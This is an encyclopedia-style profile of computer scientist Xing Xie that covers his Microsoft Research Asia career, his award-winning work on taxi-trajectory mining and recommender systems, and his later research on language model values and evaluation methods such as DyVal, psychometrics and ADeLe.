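# Xing Xie: from data mining to the values of language models

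## Who is Xing Xie, and what posts and honours has Xie held?

Xing Xie (谢幸) is a Chinese computer scientist at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. He joined the laboratory in July 2001 and became known there for data mining research, chiefly on how people move around and what they might want to read, buy or visit. Since 2022–23, he has led work on identifying the values that large language models express and aligning them with human values.

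Data mining means finding useful patterns in large collections of records. In spatial data mining, the records include positions. For example, a taxi firm's log contains a trajectory for each car, a series of its recorded positions in time order. A recommender system is software that predicts which items a user will want and ranks them, as a news site does when it picks the stories at the top of a reader's page. It has to infer what people like from what they did, because nobody can observe a preference directly.

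A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable settings, which its developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on one. Value alignment is the task of making an AI system behave in line with human values. Xie told Huizinga on *Abstracts*, a Microsoft Research podcast series, that it means finding a way to "truly and deeply embed our values into the AI model". He added that somebody first has to define those values, and that a system which looks safe still needs an evaluation to show that it is "actually doing the right thing".

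That last demand is one reason a data-mining researcher matters here. A model's values, like a shopper's tastes, have to be inferred from a record of behaviour, and Xie had spent two decades making such inferences. But a shopper's next purchase shows when a recommender system is wrong, while no equally plain event shows that somebody has measured a model's values wrongly. Xie also matters because a senior post in the research arm of one of the largest technology companies allows Xie to put a whole group of researchers to work on the question.

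### Education

Xie entered the University of Science and Technology of China in 1992, in its class for gifted teenagers below the usual university age (少年班). He graduated in computer science in 1996 and stayed for a doctorate under Chen Guoliang, which he finished in 2001, according to Microsoft Research's profile, *Xing Xie*. In 1999 he was among the first students to hold a Microsoft fellowship for doctoral students. Microsoft Research's *微软亚洲研究院资深首席研究员谢幸博士获选2023 ACM Fellow* (2024), a notice in Chinese that he had been named a 2023 ACM Fellow, mentions the fellowship.

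The thesis was titled *Optimization strategies of randomized algorithms for NP-Hard problems*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³ but not 2ⁿ. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would also yield a quick method for every problem in NP. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through n towns. There are (n − 1)!/2 possible trips, or 181,440 for ten towns and about 60 million billion for twenty, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Most computer scientists believe that no method can be quick in every case.

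A randomized algorithm makes some of its choices by chance. For the salesman, it might start with a random trip, swap two towns, and keep the swap if the trip gets shorter. It would occasionally keep a swap that makes the trip longer, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trip that no single swap can improve. This kind of search doesn't guarantee the best answer, but it often finds a good one in reasonable time. How well it works depends heavily on details such as how often to accept a bad swap and when to start over, and "optimization strategies" are, broadly, ways of settling these details well.

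None of this concerns human behaviour or human values. Xie had therefore already changed subject once, after joining Microsoft and long before turning to language models.

### Posts at Microsoft Research Asia

Xie joined Microsoft's research arm for the Asia-Pacific region as an associate researcher in July 2001. Lidong Zhou has headed the laboratory since July 2021. Zhou's job on appointment covered research in Beijing and Shanghai and cooperation with universities and companies in the region, as Liu reported in *Microsoft Research Asia Promotes Scientist Zhou Lidong to President* (2021) for the news service Yicai Global.

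Xie has never left Microsoft, but biographies from different years give different titles. Around 2018 Xie was a senior research manager, according to KAUST's *Xing Xie*, a speaker's biography from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia that lists nothing later than 2017. Around 2023 Xie was a senior principal research manager, according to HKUST(GZ)'s *XIE Xing 谢幸*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's campus in Guangzhou. In January 2024 Microsoft Research still used the Chinese equivalent of "senior principal researcher" (资深首席研究员). By July it had changed Xie's profile to "partner research manager", so the new title came in the first half of 2024. "Partner" is a grade of seniority at Microsoft, above "principal", and doesn't mean owning a share of the firm.

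Xie became Assistant Managing Director some time between May 2025 and January 2026. He was still a partner on 30 April 2025, when Microsoft Research published *祝贺微软亚洲研究院谢幸博士荣获“北京市劳动模范”称号!* (2025), a notice congratulating him. In the podcast episode of 5 May 2025, Microsoft Research's *Abstracts* (2025), the host Gretchen Huizinga introduced him as partner research manager. By January 2026 the byline on the episode's web page listed him as Assistant Managing Director, and the laboratory's profile of him had the same title in April 2026. Biographies that still call him a partner research manager are out of date.

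In Chinese the new title is 副院长, deputy head of the institute. Several people can hold it, so it is less grand, or at least less singular, than it sounds in English. *Dr. Zhang Dongmei*, from the American Chamber of Commerce in China, lists the computer scientist Dongmei Zhang under the same title, as leader of research on data, knowledge and software engineering. Holders of the post can also stay in research. When Microsoft described the laboratory in about 2018, the Assistant Managing Director Ming Zhou also headed the group for natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Xie likewise still leads a research team.

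That team's research has shifted, and Xie's biographies show roughly when. KAUST's biography, from about 2018, lists Xie's subjects as data mining, social computing (the study of social behaviour with and through computers) and ubiquitous computing (computing in phones, vehicles and everyday objects). HKUST(GZ)'s, from about 2023, replaces ubiquitous computing with responsible AI, research on making AI systems fair, safe and accountable. In July 2024, the news on Xie's Microsoft Research profile still included Xie's Chinese-language books *Mobile Data Mining* (2017) and *Recommender Systems* (2022). In April 2026, the list went back only to a workshop on responsible AI in October 2022. A profile is partly advertising, though, and this one still names data mining among its subjects.

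In January 2024 Xie directed the joint laboratory that Microsoft runs with his old university, the University of Science and Technology of China, and supervised doctoral students there part-time, according to Microsoft Research. He had been supervising students there since at least about 2018.

### Three fellowships

Xie is a fellow of three professional societies. Each fellowship is a grade of membership awarded for achievement, not a job.

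By about 2018, Xie was a distinguished member of the China Computer Federation (CCF), China's national computing society. The University of Science and Technology of China announced his election as a CCF fellow in January 2021. He is also a fellow of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), in the class of 2022. Microsoft Research lists this fellowship among his awards without saying why he received it. It describes the IEEE as one of the world's largest professional technical organisations, and the fellowship as an annual honour for members with outstanding achievements in fields such as computing and engineering.

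The last honour came from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society with nearly 110,000 members, fewer than 1% of whom are fellows. Xie had been an ACM Distinguished Member, a lower grade, since 2019. According to Microsoft Research, the ACM announced its 68 fellows for 2023 in January 2024, including Xie and five other Microsoft researchers. Microsoft Research says Xie was chosen for outstanding contributions to spatial data mining and recommender systems.

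Xie's fellowships were not awarded for research on AI values. The CCF election came before Xie began that research. Microsoft's list gives no grounds for the IEEE honour, but the date suggests that it, too, probably recognised earlier work. The date of the ACM fellowship is less conclusive, because by the end of 2023 Xie's group had already published surveys and position papers on language models, but the stated grounds make clear that it was for other work. In the same notice, Microsoft Research supports the case for the fellowship with papers on location data that had won test-of-time awards, which go to older research that has remained influential. It mentions responsible AI separately, as Xie's focus "in recent years".

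### Other honours and service

The CCF also gave Xie its Green Bamboo Award (青竹奖) in 2019 and a first-class natural science prize in 2023. The 2023 prize was also for work in the older field, on basic theories and methods of data mining for recommender systems, although the group was giving more and more of its attention to the newer field that year. At NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, Xie shared an Outstanding Paper award with colleagues from the laboratory and other co-authors.

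In April 2025 the Beijing federation of trade unions named Xie a Beijing model worker (北京市劳动模范), a civic title that Chinese authorities and unions give for exemplary work in any trade. Microsoft Research said the title recognised Xie's many years of achievement in computing. In its notice, it emphasised Xie's location research and a popular open-source collection of recommender software, and mentioned more than 60,000 citations of Xie's papers.

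Xie's publication totals have grown fast. KAUST's biography, from about 2018, lists more than 200 papers and over 50 patents filed or granted. HKUST(GZ)'s, from about 2023, lists more than 300 papers with over 40,000 citations and an h-index of 100, which means that 100 of the papers had at least 100 citations each. These are large numbers for any computer scientist. But they combine the work on data mining with the work on values, and most of the papers have several authors, so the totals don't measure how good the work on values is or how much of it is Xie's own. Most of the biographies come from Xie's employer or from hosts introducing a speaker, so their dates and titles are more dependable than praise such as "pioneer".

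In October 2009 Xie helped to found the Chinese chapter of SIGSPATIAL, the ACM's special interest group for research on spatial data. It was the group's first regional chapter. (The English version of his HKUST(GZ) biography calls him the founder, but the Chinese version says he took part in founding it.) In 2021 and 2022 he co-chaired the programme committee of the group's international conference, which decides which papers to accept.

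His editorial posts, with dates from Microsoft Research, show the same shift as the biographies. Xie was an editor of *GeoInformatica*, a journal of geographic computing, from 2011 to 2022, of *Pervasive and Mobile Computing* from 2013 to 2021, and of *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* from 2021 to 2025. He has been an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* since 2012, and of *ACM Transactions on Social Computing* and a CCF journal on pervasive computing since 2018.

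The dates of Xie's senior reviewing posts at conferences also match the timing of the change of subject. Xie first held such a post at the Web Conference, a regular venue for research on search and recommendation, in 2007. The posts at the main machine-learning conferences are all recent: NeurIPS from 2023, ICLR from 2024 and ICML in 2026. These dates are weak evidence on their own, because the machine-learning conferences have grown so much that they recruit senior reviewers from many fields.

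## What did Xie's research on location data and recommendations find?

The ACM made Xie a fellow for work on spatial data and recommender systems, two fields where the records are full of gaps. A taxi's log may hold one position every few minutes, with no trace of what the driver did in between. A shop's records show the few things each customer bought and very little about the thousands they didn't buy. Much of the research is about finding good ways to guess the missing data. Xie co-authored all five location papers that later won prizes but was not the lead author of any.

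### Map matching

A GPS receiver is often several metres off, so a car on one road can show up on the next road over. Map matching means working out which roads the vehicle took. This is fairly easy with a reading every ten seconds, but taxis report less often to save power and communication costs. In *An Interactive-Voting Based Map Matching Algorithm*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2010) looked at a week of logs from more than 10,000 Beijing taxis and found an average gap of 3.27 minutes between readings. A car at 40 km/h covers two kilometres in three minutes, enough to pass several junctions in a dense city.

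Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *Map-Matching for Low-Sampling-Rate GPS Trajectories*, had already proposed ST-Matching, a method for such sparse logs. For each reading, it lists the nearby places on the road network where the car might have been. These are the reading's candidates. It then scores every possible step from a candidate of one reading to a candidate of the next:

F = N × V × T

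N is high if the new candidate lies close to its GPS reading. It follows a normal distribution, N = exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²)/(σ√2π), where x is the distance between reading and candidate, μ is the average error and σ is its spread. V is the straight-line distance between the two readings divided by the length of the shortest road route between the two candidates, so a roundabout route scores low. T should be higher for roads whose typical speed fits the car's speed. ST-Matching picks the chain of candidates with the highest total score.

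There is something odd about T. In the formula that Yuan and colleagues print, it is the cosine similarity between two lists: the typical speeds v₁, …, vₖ of the k road segments on the route, and the car's average speed s repeated k times. But s then cancels out:

T = Σ(vᵤs) / (√Σvᵤ² × √(ks²)) = Σvᵤ / √(kΣvᵤ²)

The remaining formula measures only how even the typical speeds are along the route, so T is always 1 on a single segment. Lou and colleagues had justified using speed with the example of a car that averages 80 km/h and so must be on the highway, not on the service road beside it. If each of those roads is a single segment, the printed formula gives both the same T.

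Yuan and colleagues kept this scoring and changed how the method chooses a route. In a plain total, a reading on the far side of the city counts as much as the one next door. Their algorithm gives nearby readings more weight, and works like this:

1. For each reading, find the road segments within 100 metres, and take the nearest point on each as a candidate. Keep at most five.
2. Score every step between candidates of neighbouring readings with F.
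3. Pick one reading, p. Multiply the score of each step by exp(−x²/β²), where x is the distance from p to the farther end of the step and β is 7 km. The weight is 0.98 at one kilometre, 0.37 at seven and 0.02 at fourteen.
4. For each candidate of p, find the best-scoring route for the whole journey that passes through that candidate. Add one vote to every candidate on that route.
5. Do the same for all the other readings. At each reading, the candidate with the most votes wins, and the shortest road routes between the winners make up the answer. If two candidates tie, the one with the better-scoring route wins.

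Suppose a taxi drives along an elevated expressway and sends readings at A, B and C, a kilometre apart. A and C each have one candidate, on the expressway, and C's is 5 metres away. B has two candidates, one on the expressway 15 metres away and one on a local street 5 metres away. Matching each reading to its nearest road would put the taxi on the street at B. But the nearest ramps are some way off, so driving from the expressway to that spot on the street takes two kilometres, and driving back takes another two. Suppose also that σ is 20 metres, μ is zero, N is scaled so that a perfect fit is 1, and T is 1.

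| Step | N | V | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to expressway at B | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A to street at B | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Expressway at B to C | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Street at B to C | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

With A as the chosen reading, the weights are 0.98 for the step to B and 0.92 for the step to C. The expressway route scores about 1.6 and the street route about 0.9, excluding A's own score, which is the same for both. So A's candidate and C's candidate each add a vote to the expressway at B. The expressway candidate at B adds a third, because its best route passes through that candidate. Only the street candidate adds a vote to the street, so the expressway wins by three to one. ST-Matching's plain total would give the same answer on a journey this short, but the weights matter on long ones.

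Yuan and colleagues tested the algorithm on 26 journeys in Beijing, totalling 643 kilometres, for which people had marked the true route by hand. When readings were between 1.5 and 6.5 minutes apart, the algorithm matched about 70% of the points correctly, a 10% improvement on ST-Matching, and took about as long to run. When the gaps were longer, the improvement fell to about 5%.

That is a real gain, but about three points in ten are still matched to the wrong road, and 26 journeys in one city is a small test. The method was also compared only with ST-Matching, which Yuan and colleagues considered the only earlier method designed for such sparse data. Three of the five authors, including Xie, had worked on ST-Matching. The team left open how to account for road density. Readings should probably influence each other less where the roads are dense, because there are more possible routes between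 them, but the weight depends on distance alone.

Later researchers have found other faults. *An Improved Interactive-voting based Map Matching Algorithm Considering Path Correlation* (2024) reports that the voting algorithm produces mismatches and runs slowly on sparse data, and changes the formulas for N and V. In *Feature based Map Matching*, Yin, Shah and colleagues (2018) criticized most of the field's work for neglecting how drivers choose their routes. The voting algorithm is open to the same criticism because it assumes that drivers tend to take short routes, and drivers who know a city often don't.

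### Routes learned from taxi drivers

Yuan, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2010) used taxi drivers' knowledge to give directions. An experienced driver knows which short cuts jam at half past five and chooses routes accordingly. *T-Drive* mined the logs of more than 33,000 taxis to find the route that is fastest in practice at a given time of day.

The system treats the road segments that taxis use most as landmarks. It links these landmarks into a graph and estimates the travel time between each linked pair. The same trip may take five minutes at noon and twenty at rush hour, so instead of using one average, the system groups similar travel times and splits the day at the hours when the mix of groups changes. To answer a request, it first finds a fast sequence of landmarks and then fills in the exact roads between them.

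In the journal version of *T-Drive*, Yuan and colleagues report that 60–70% of the suggested routes were faster than those of competing methods and 20% were the same, leaving 10–20% slower. About half of the routes were at least 20% faster. They tested the system both on the road and with simulated requests.

In *Driving with Knowledge from the Physical World*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2011) turned this into an online service. It used the taxis as moving sensors for live as well as past traffic. A central system combined their reports with web maps and weather forecasts, and it tailored the route to each driver because a cautious driver may take longer than a taxi driver on the same road.

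Both systems depend on where taxis go. A road that taxis rarely use can't become a landmark, however fast it is, and a city with few taxis would provide much less data than Beijing.

### What districts are for

The same kind of log can also show what people do in a place. In *Discovering Regions of Different Functions in a City* (2012), Yuan, Zheng and Xie tried to identify Beijing's residential, business, entertainment and other districts. A list of the shops and offices in each district isn't enough, because restaurants, for example, are everywhere, and a small one may feed the neighbours while a famous one draws visitors from across the city. Two districts with the same mix of places can therefore have different functions. People's movements help to tell such districts apart. On workdays people leave a residential area in the morning and come back in the evening, whereas an entertainment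 area fills up in the evening, or all day at weekends.

For each of 2010 and 2011, Yuan and colleagues had a list of Beijing's points of interest (such as restaurants, schools and shopping malls) and three months of logs from more than 12,000 taxis. They divided the city into regions along its major roads by processing the map as an image. The software thickened the roads until small details such as separate lanes merged, thinned them again to single lines, and took each enclosed area as a region.

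The next step uses a topic model, a method for sorting texts. It finds groups of words that tend to occur together in documents, such as "goal", "league" and "referee". Each group is a topic, and each document is a mixture of topics. Nobody has to specify the topics in advance. Yuan and colleagues treated each region as a document and each function as a topic. The words were movement patterns, such as "arrives from region 12 between six and eight on a weekday evening". The researchers divided time into two-hour slots, 12 for weekdays and 12 for weekends.

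The points of interest come in as background information about the document, much like an author's name or a list of keywords. For region r, the model takes a list xᵣ of how densely each kind of place occurs there, and sets

αᵣₖ = exp(xᵣ · λₖ)

where λₖ is a list of weights that the model learns for function k. A higher αᵣₖ means that the model expects more of function k in region r before it looks at any movement. If universities have a large weight for some function, a region full of universities starts out with a strong leaning towards it, and the taxi trips then confirm or correct this.

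Finally, the method groups regions with similar mixtures and estimates where within them each function is strongest. A shopping street, for instance, may run through several regions without filling any of them. People then named the groups, partly by hand, using the output as a guide.

Yuan and colleagues found that combining places and movement worked better than simpler methods that used only one of them. An area's function is harder to check than a taxi's route, though, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a street of offices with bars on the ground floor is a business district. Taxi passengers also aren't a fair sample of a city, and the data includes fewer taxi trips to areas that people mostly reach by bus or on foot. The method could also use phone records or social media posts, but these have their own biases.

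### Xie's part in the location papers

ACM SIGSPATIAL's *Award Recipients* has two of these papers among the group's ten-year awards. Microsoft Research lists test-of-time awards for the other three.

| Paper | Lead author | Xie's place among authors | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Map-Matching for Low-Sampling-Rate GPS Trajectories* | Yin Lou | Fourth of six | SIGSPATIAL ten-year award, 2019 |
| *An Interactive-Voting Based Map Matching Algorithm* | Jing Yuan | Fourth of five | IEEE MDM test of time, 2023 |
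| *T-Drive* (conference version) | Jing Yuan | Fifth of seven | SIGSPATIAL honourable mention, 2020 |
| *Driving with Knowledge from the Physical World* | Jing Yuan | Third of four | SIGKDD China test of time, 2021 |
| *Discovering Regions of Different Functions in a City* | Jing Yuan | Third of three | KDD test of time, 2022 |

Yuan earned bachelor's and doctoral degrees at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), where Xie had also studied, and did the voting research as an intern at Microsoft Research Asia. USTC treats Yuan as the main contributor to *T-Drive* in *The ACM SIGSPATIAL 2020 “10-Year Impact Award” Honorable Mention*. Yu Zheng, another researcher at the laboratory, is an author on all five papers and is listed before Xie on each.

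In computer science, the lead author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often a senior supervisor. An author in the middle may have contributed almost anything, from a central idea to comments on a draft. So the author lists show that Xie took part in this research over several years, but not which ideas were his.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems have a similar problem with sparse records. The standard approach is collaborative filtering. If two people liked many of the same films, the system recommends to each what the other enjoyed. This works badly when people have rated few films, and it can't recommend a film that nobody has rated yet.

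*Collaborative Knowledge Base Embedding for Recommender Systems* (2016) added facts about the items themselves. Fuzheng Zhang was the lead author, and Xie was the fourth of five. The second author, Yuan, also co-wrote the taxi papers, and Microsoft's page for the district paper gives the full name as Nicholas Jing Yuan.

Their system represents every user and every item as a list of numbers, or vector, and learns four vectors for each item:

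- η comes from users' past choices, as in ordinary collaborative filtering.
- v comes from a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "this film – has director – that person". The system learns vectors for films, people and relations such that, after a conversion specific to the relation, the film's vector plus the relation's vector lands near the director's.
- x comes from text, such as a plot summary. A neural network learns to squeeze the text into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the original, and those few numbers become x.
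- z comes from an image, such as a film poster or book cover, in the same way.

The score of an item for a user with vector u is then

score = u · (η + v + x + z)

Suppose u is (1, 2) and the four item vectors are (0.1, 0), (0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.1) and (0, 0.1). They add up to (0.6, 0.4), and the score is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4. For a film that nobody has rated, η holds no useful information, but the system can still rank the film using the other three vectors.

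The system trains on pairs of items, one the user chose and one the user didn't. It turns the difference between their scores into a probability that the user prefers the chosen item, then adjusts the vectors to raise that probability. It trains all four kinds of vector together, so a pattern in people's choices can also change how the system represents the graph.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on MovieLens-1M, a standard set of a million film ratings, and on a set of book preferences from Microsoft's search engine Bing. They measured how many of the items a user actually chose appeared near the top of the ranked list, and report that the system beat several widely used methods. Because such tests compare predictions with choices people have already made, they can't show whether people would have been happier with something they never saw.

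Some of the criticism came from the same people. In *Multi-Task Feature Learning for Knowledge Graph Enhanced Recommendation* (2019), Hongwei Wang, Zhang, Xie and others wrote that the graph part of the 2016 system is better suited to filling in missing facts in a graph than to recommendation. Their new system trains a recommender and a graph model side by side and lets them share what they learn about each item. Their 2018 system, RippleNet, starts from the items a user has liked and spreads outwards through the graph to related ones. They wrote that it was poor at learning which kinds of relation matter.

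Logs of taxi trips and purchases also raise a privacy problem, since a trip may start at somebody's home. One response is federated learning, in which each device trains on its own records and sends back only changes to the shared model. The raw records stay on the device, but the changes can still leak some information about them. *FedX*, a paper led by Sungwon Han and listed on Xie's Microsoft Research profile, applies federated learning to unlabelled data.

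## Why did Xie move from data mining to evaluating language models?

The move began with problems in recommender systems, including privacy, and sped up after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Societal AI*, a Microsoft Research blog post from May 2025, Xie and two colleagues traced the newer work back "nearly a decade". They wrote that early research on personalised recommendations had found echo chambers, where people keep meeting the same opinions, and polarisation between groups, which led the laboratory to study privacy, fairness and transparency. Xie's employer published this neat account after the fact, but some of Xie's papers from before ChatGPT support it.

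One of them, from 2021, is on Efficient-FedRec, a news recommender by Jingwei Yi, Xie and others that uses federated learning. Xie (2022) explained in *Responsible AI Research at Microsoft Research Asia*, the slides for a keynote, that a typical recommender built on BERT, an early language model, had 110.7 million parameters (adjustable settings), too many to keep sending to phones. But 110 million of them were in the part that reads the articles, which are public. The server therefore handles that part, and the phone handles only the small remainder, which deals with the reader, using ready-made vectors for the articles. Xie was thus already working with language models in 2021, though as components of a recommender.

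### When the change happened

Xie gave the keynote on 24 October 2022, at an online workshop he co-chaired. The programme is in Microsoft Research's *Responsible AI Workshop* (2022). Privacy was only one of the keynote's four topics. The others were explaining models' decisions, making models robust, and stopping them from producing abusive or biased text.

Xie argued that larger models would not fix the last problem by themselves. The largest language models had grown from 94 million parameters in 2018 to 530 billion, more than 5,000 times as many. But Gehman and colleagues (2020) had found that toxic language persisted as models grew, and Nadeem and colleagues (2021) had found that social bias increased. Near the end, Xie asked how to align AI with human values "dynamically" and called for a framework for evaluating responsible AI. This was five weeks before ChatGPT came out, and these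 became the two main subjects of Xie's later work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2022 | Workshop on responsible AI |
| 21 November 2022 | First lecture in a series on responsible AI |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 28 February 2023 | Workshop on law and ethics for large models |
| 11 April 2023 | Workshop on large models and human intelligence |
| 16 May 2023 | Workshop on AI's impact on society |
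| Mid-2023 | Value Compass, the project on models' values, begins |
| July 2023 | Survey of how researchers evaluate language models |
| October 2023 | Paper on psychometrics |
| March 2025 | White paper on Societal AI; paper on the ADeLe method |

The move accelerated in 2023. The laboratory held three workshops in eleven weeks that spring. According to Microsoft Research's *Societal AI*, a record of the lecture series, the first four speakers were three machine learning researchers and a neuroscientist. From March to November 2023, the speakers came from political science, law and sociology.

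### Xie's reasons

In May 2025 Xie told Huizinga that the white paper was a response to the changes in AI, particularly since ChatGPT. He said models had begun to reshape education, the economy and "even the way we understand ourselves", and the laboratory felt an urgent need to understand these changes. He also said the laboratory had been working with psychologists, sociologists, lawyers and philosophers for 30 months, or since about November 2022. That date is roughly right for the collaboration, but the October keynote shows that some of the concerns came earlier.

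Xie had given a broader reason in Microsoft Research's *Shaping the Future with Societal AI* (2023). The biases and values in a language model's training text affect its output. He wanted AI to follow the "mainstream values of human society", and wanted better ways to measure both its values and its intelligence. The title of an article he published in Chinese in October 2023 translates as "Giving AI human values is as important as giving it human intelligence" (让AI拥有人类的价值观,和让AI拥有人类智能同样重要).

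By 2025 Xie was saying that AI was becoming a "social actor" and no longer only a technical tool. The phrase is useful if it means that a chatbot's answers can change how people treat each other. This doesn't imply that a chatbot has intentions or responsibilities as a person does, and the reasons for studying its effects apply even if it has neither.

Xie gave all these reasons on Microsoft's own channels, where people are unlikely to mention career incentives. Language models were drawing people and money from most other parts of computer science in 2023, and many data-mining researchers moved to them without any special interest in values. The 2022 slides are the best evidence that Xie's interest wasn't just a reaction to the boom.

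### The case for working with social scientists

Xie's main argument is that computer scientists shouldn't invent a theory of human values when others have studied the subject for centuries. His group could borrow from psychologists' lists of basic values and from moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgement through a few basic concerns such as care and fairness. For evaluation, they could build on psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities, traits and attitudes that nobody can observe directly. In 2022, the workshop's organisers had similarly argued that sociologists could help with fairness because they study how societies become unequal, and that psychologists could explain why people want a model to be transparent.

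The collaboration has been slow. Xie told Huizinga that the two sides "speak different languages" and do research at very different speeds. The group tried workshops, visits, joint projects and shared interns. Microsoft Research also reported a serious shortage of people who could do both kinds of research. It thought computer scientists would have to get used to a different role, because this time the social sciences were supplying the tools.

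James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, presented some evidence for mixing fields at the 2022 workshop. He had analysed tens of millions of research papers and patents, and found that surprising work was the best predictor of outsized success. Such work most often came from people in one field who solved a problem in a distant one and published for that field's readers. This gives some support to moves like Xie's, although a risky strategy can produce more failures as well as more great successes.

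Two other speakers at the workshop raised harder problems. Pascale Fung, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said that engineers could help define the values for AI but shouldn't be the ones who decide. Fung proposed keeping the values outside the model, as a separate input that people can change. This makes it easier to adapt a system to another culture or a new law, but whoever controls the input can supply bad values, and the model may not follow the values it gets. Xie has since spoken of embedding values "deeply" in the model itself. Embedding protects better against both problems but makes mistakes harder to correct.

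Jonathan Zhu, of City University of Hong Kong, wanted evaluation to work more like evidence-based medicine, with evaluators completely independent of the product, its data and the researchers responsible for it. Bringing in outside psychologists makes the work better informed, and published methods let outsiders repeat the tests, but the project doesn't meet Zhu's standard if Microsoft, which sells AI products, still runs it.

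Researchers who borrow a theory of values still have to decide which values a model should have when those values conflict, because a psychologist can only find out what people value. Xie acknowledges that there is a lot of debate about how to define human values. Social scientists can inform that debate, but they have no special authority to settle it.

The collaboration has at least produced joint research. David Stillwell of Cambridge and Fang Luo of Beijing Normal University both spoke at the workshop, Stillwell on predicting personality from video interviews and Luo on a game that measures creativity. A year later, both co-authored the group's paper on psychometrics.

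### Evaluating language models

In July 2023 Yupeng Chang, Xie and others published *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They organised the research by what to test, which benchmarks (standard sets of questions) to use, and how to run the tests. The subjects to test included reasoning, ethics, medicine, education, natural and social science, and models that act as agents, as well as language tasks. They also collected cases where models did well or badly, and argued that evaluation should be a discipline in its own right.

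Once a fixed benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in the training data, and then a high score may show only that the model has memorised the answers. Xie told Huizinga in December 2023 that even slight changes to a test could cause substantial drops in performance.

One response from Xie's group was DyVal, which generates new questions on demand. It builds each question from a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of steps linked by arrows that never loop back. In an arithmetic question, one step might add 3 and 5, the next multiply the result by 2, and the last subtract 4, giving 12. Changing the numbers produces a new question of the same kind, and adding steps makes it harder. Because the software builds the question from these steps, it can also compute the right answer. This works well for arithmetic and logic, but there is no such procedure for a question about how to comfort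 a friend.

In a lecture to the laboratory in June 2025, Bernard Koch, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, described how benchmarks had narrowed AI research. He had studied the field's history from 1956 to 2021, using interviews, archives and computational analysis. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which favoured deep learning (the use of large neural networks) and discouraged work on alternatives that might have been easier to understand or cheaper to run. This supports Xie's complaint about narrow tests, but a popular new test could narrow research in the same way, even if it were based on good theory.

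### The argument for psychometrics

In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proposed a more basic change, which was to measure constructs instead of performance on specific tasks. A construct is an underlying ability or trait, such as critical thinking, that shows up in many tasks. They argued that tests of specific tasks give no scientific basis for predicting how a model will do on a new task, or for explaining why it gets one question right and a similar one wrong.

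Xie used game design as an example. An employer who knows how creative someone is, and how well they think critically and communicate, can judge whether they are likely to be good at designing games even if they have never done it. If models have similar underlying abilities, a small set of tests could predict their performance on many tasks.

Psychometrics also has standard ways to check the test itself. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Xie thought AI evaluation lacked this kind of check and was still "far from" a scientific standard.

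Human tests may not work on models, though, and Xie raised several of the problems himself:

- **Different patterns of ability.** An adult who can do long division can almost certainly add, so a human test can skip the addition. A model may have gaps that no person would have. Some abilities that matter a lot for people may also matter little for a model.
- **No stable population.** Psychologists check a test on a large sample of people. There are far fewer models, many of them are close relatives, and new ones keep replacing them.
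- **Memorised tests.** Many psychological tests are online, so a model may have seen both the questions and discussions of the answers.

A test's reliability depends on the population that takes it. In classical test theory, reliability is the variance of test-takers' true scores divided by the variance of their observed scores, which also includes measurement error. If the true scores have a variance of 90 and the error has a variance of 10, reliability is 90/100, or 0.9. If a group of very similar models takes the same test, and their true scores have a variance of only 10 with the same error variance, reliability falls to 10/20, or 0.5. So a reliability figure from human students is little evidence of how well the test separates language models.

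Xie replied that researchers should adapt psychometrics to AI, not simply give models human tests. That is sensible, but it is a significant concession, because much of an established test's value comes from decades of evidence about how people's scores relate to their lives. Researchers have to gather such evidence again for an adapted test.

### ADeLe

José Hernández-Orallo, another co-author of the psychometrics paper, told the laboratory in July 2024 that evaluation is mostly about predicting whether a system will work under particular conditions, which is more useful than knowing whether it is accurate in general. Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo, Xie and many others put this idea into practice with ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which they introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Zhou and Xie later explained it on Microsoft Research's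 blog.

The method has three steps:

1. **Rate the tasks.** Written rubrics define 18 scales for what a question demands, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A language model, GPT-4o, uses them to rate each question, from 0 for no demand up to 5 or more. A question about drug doses might get a 4 for medical knowledge and a 1 for arithmetic.
2. **Profile the model.** The researchers plot how often a model succeeds at each level of a scale and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Its 18 scores make up its profile.
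3. **Predict success.** A separate program learns from a model's past results how the 18 demands relate to success. It can then estimate the model's chance on a new question from the ratings alone.

The curve in the second step is of a kind long familiar in psychometrics:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the ability, d is the demand and a is how steeply success falls as demand rises. Suppose θ is 3.2 and a is 2. The chance of success is then about 92% at a demand of 2, 50% at 3.2 and about 17% at 4.

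Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and tested 15 language models. About 88% of the time, they could predict whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, would get a question right. Predictions based on the ratings were better than those based on the text of the question, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

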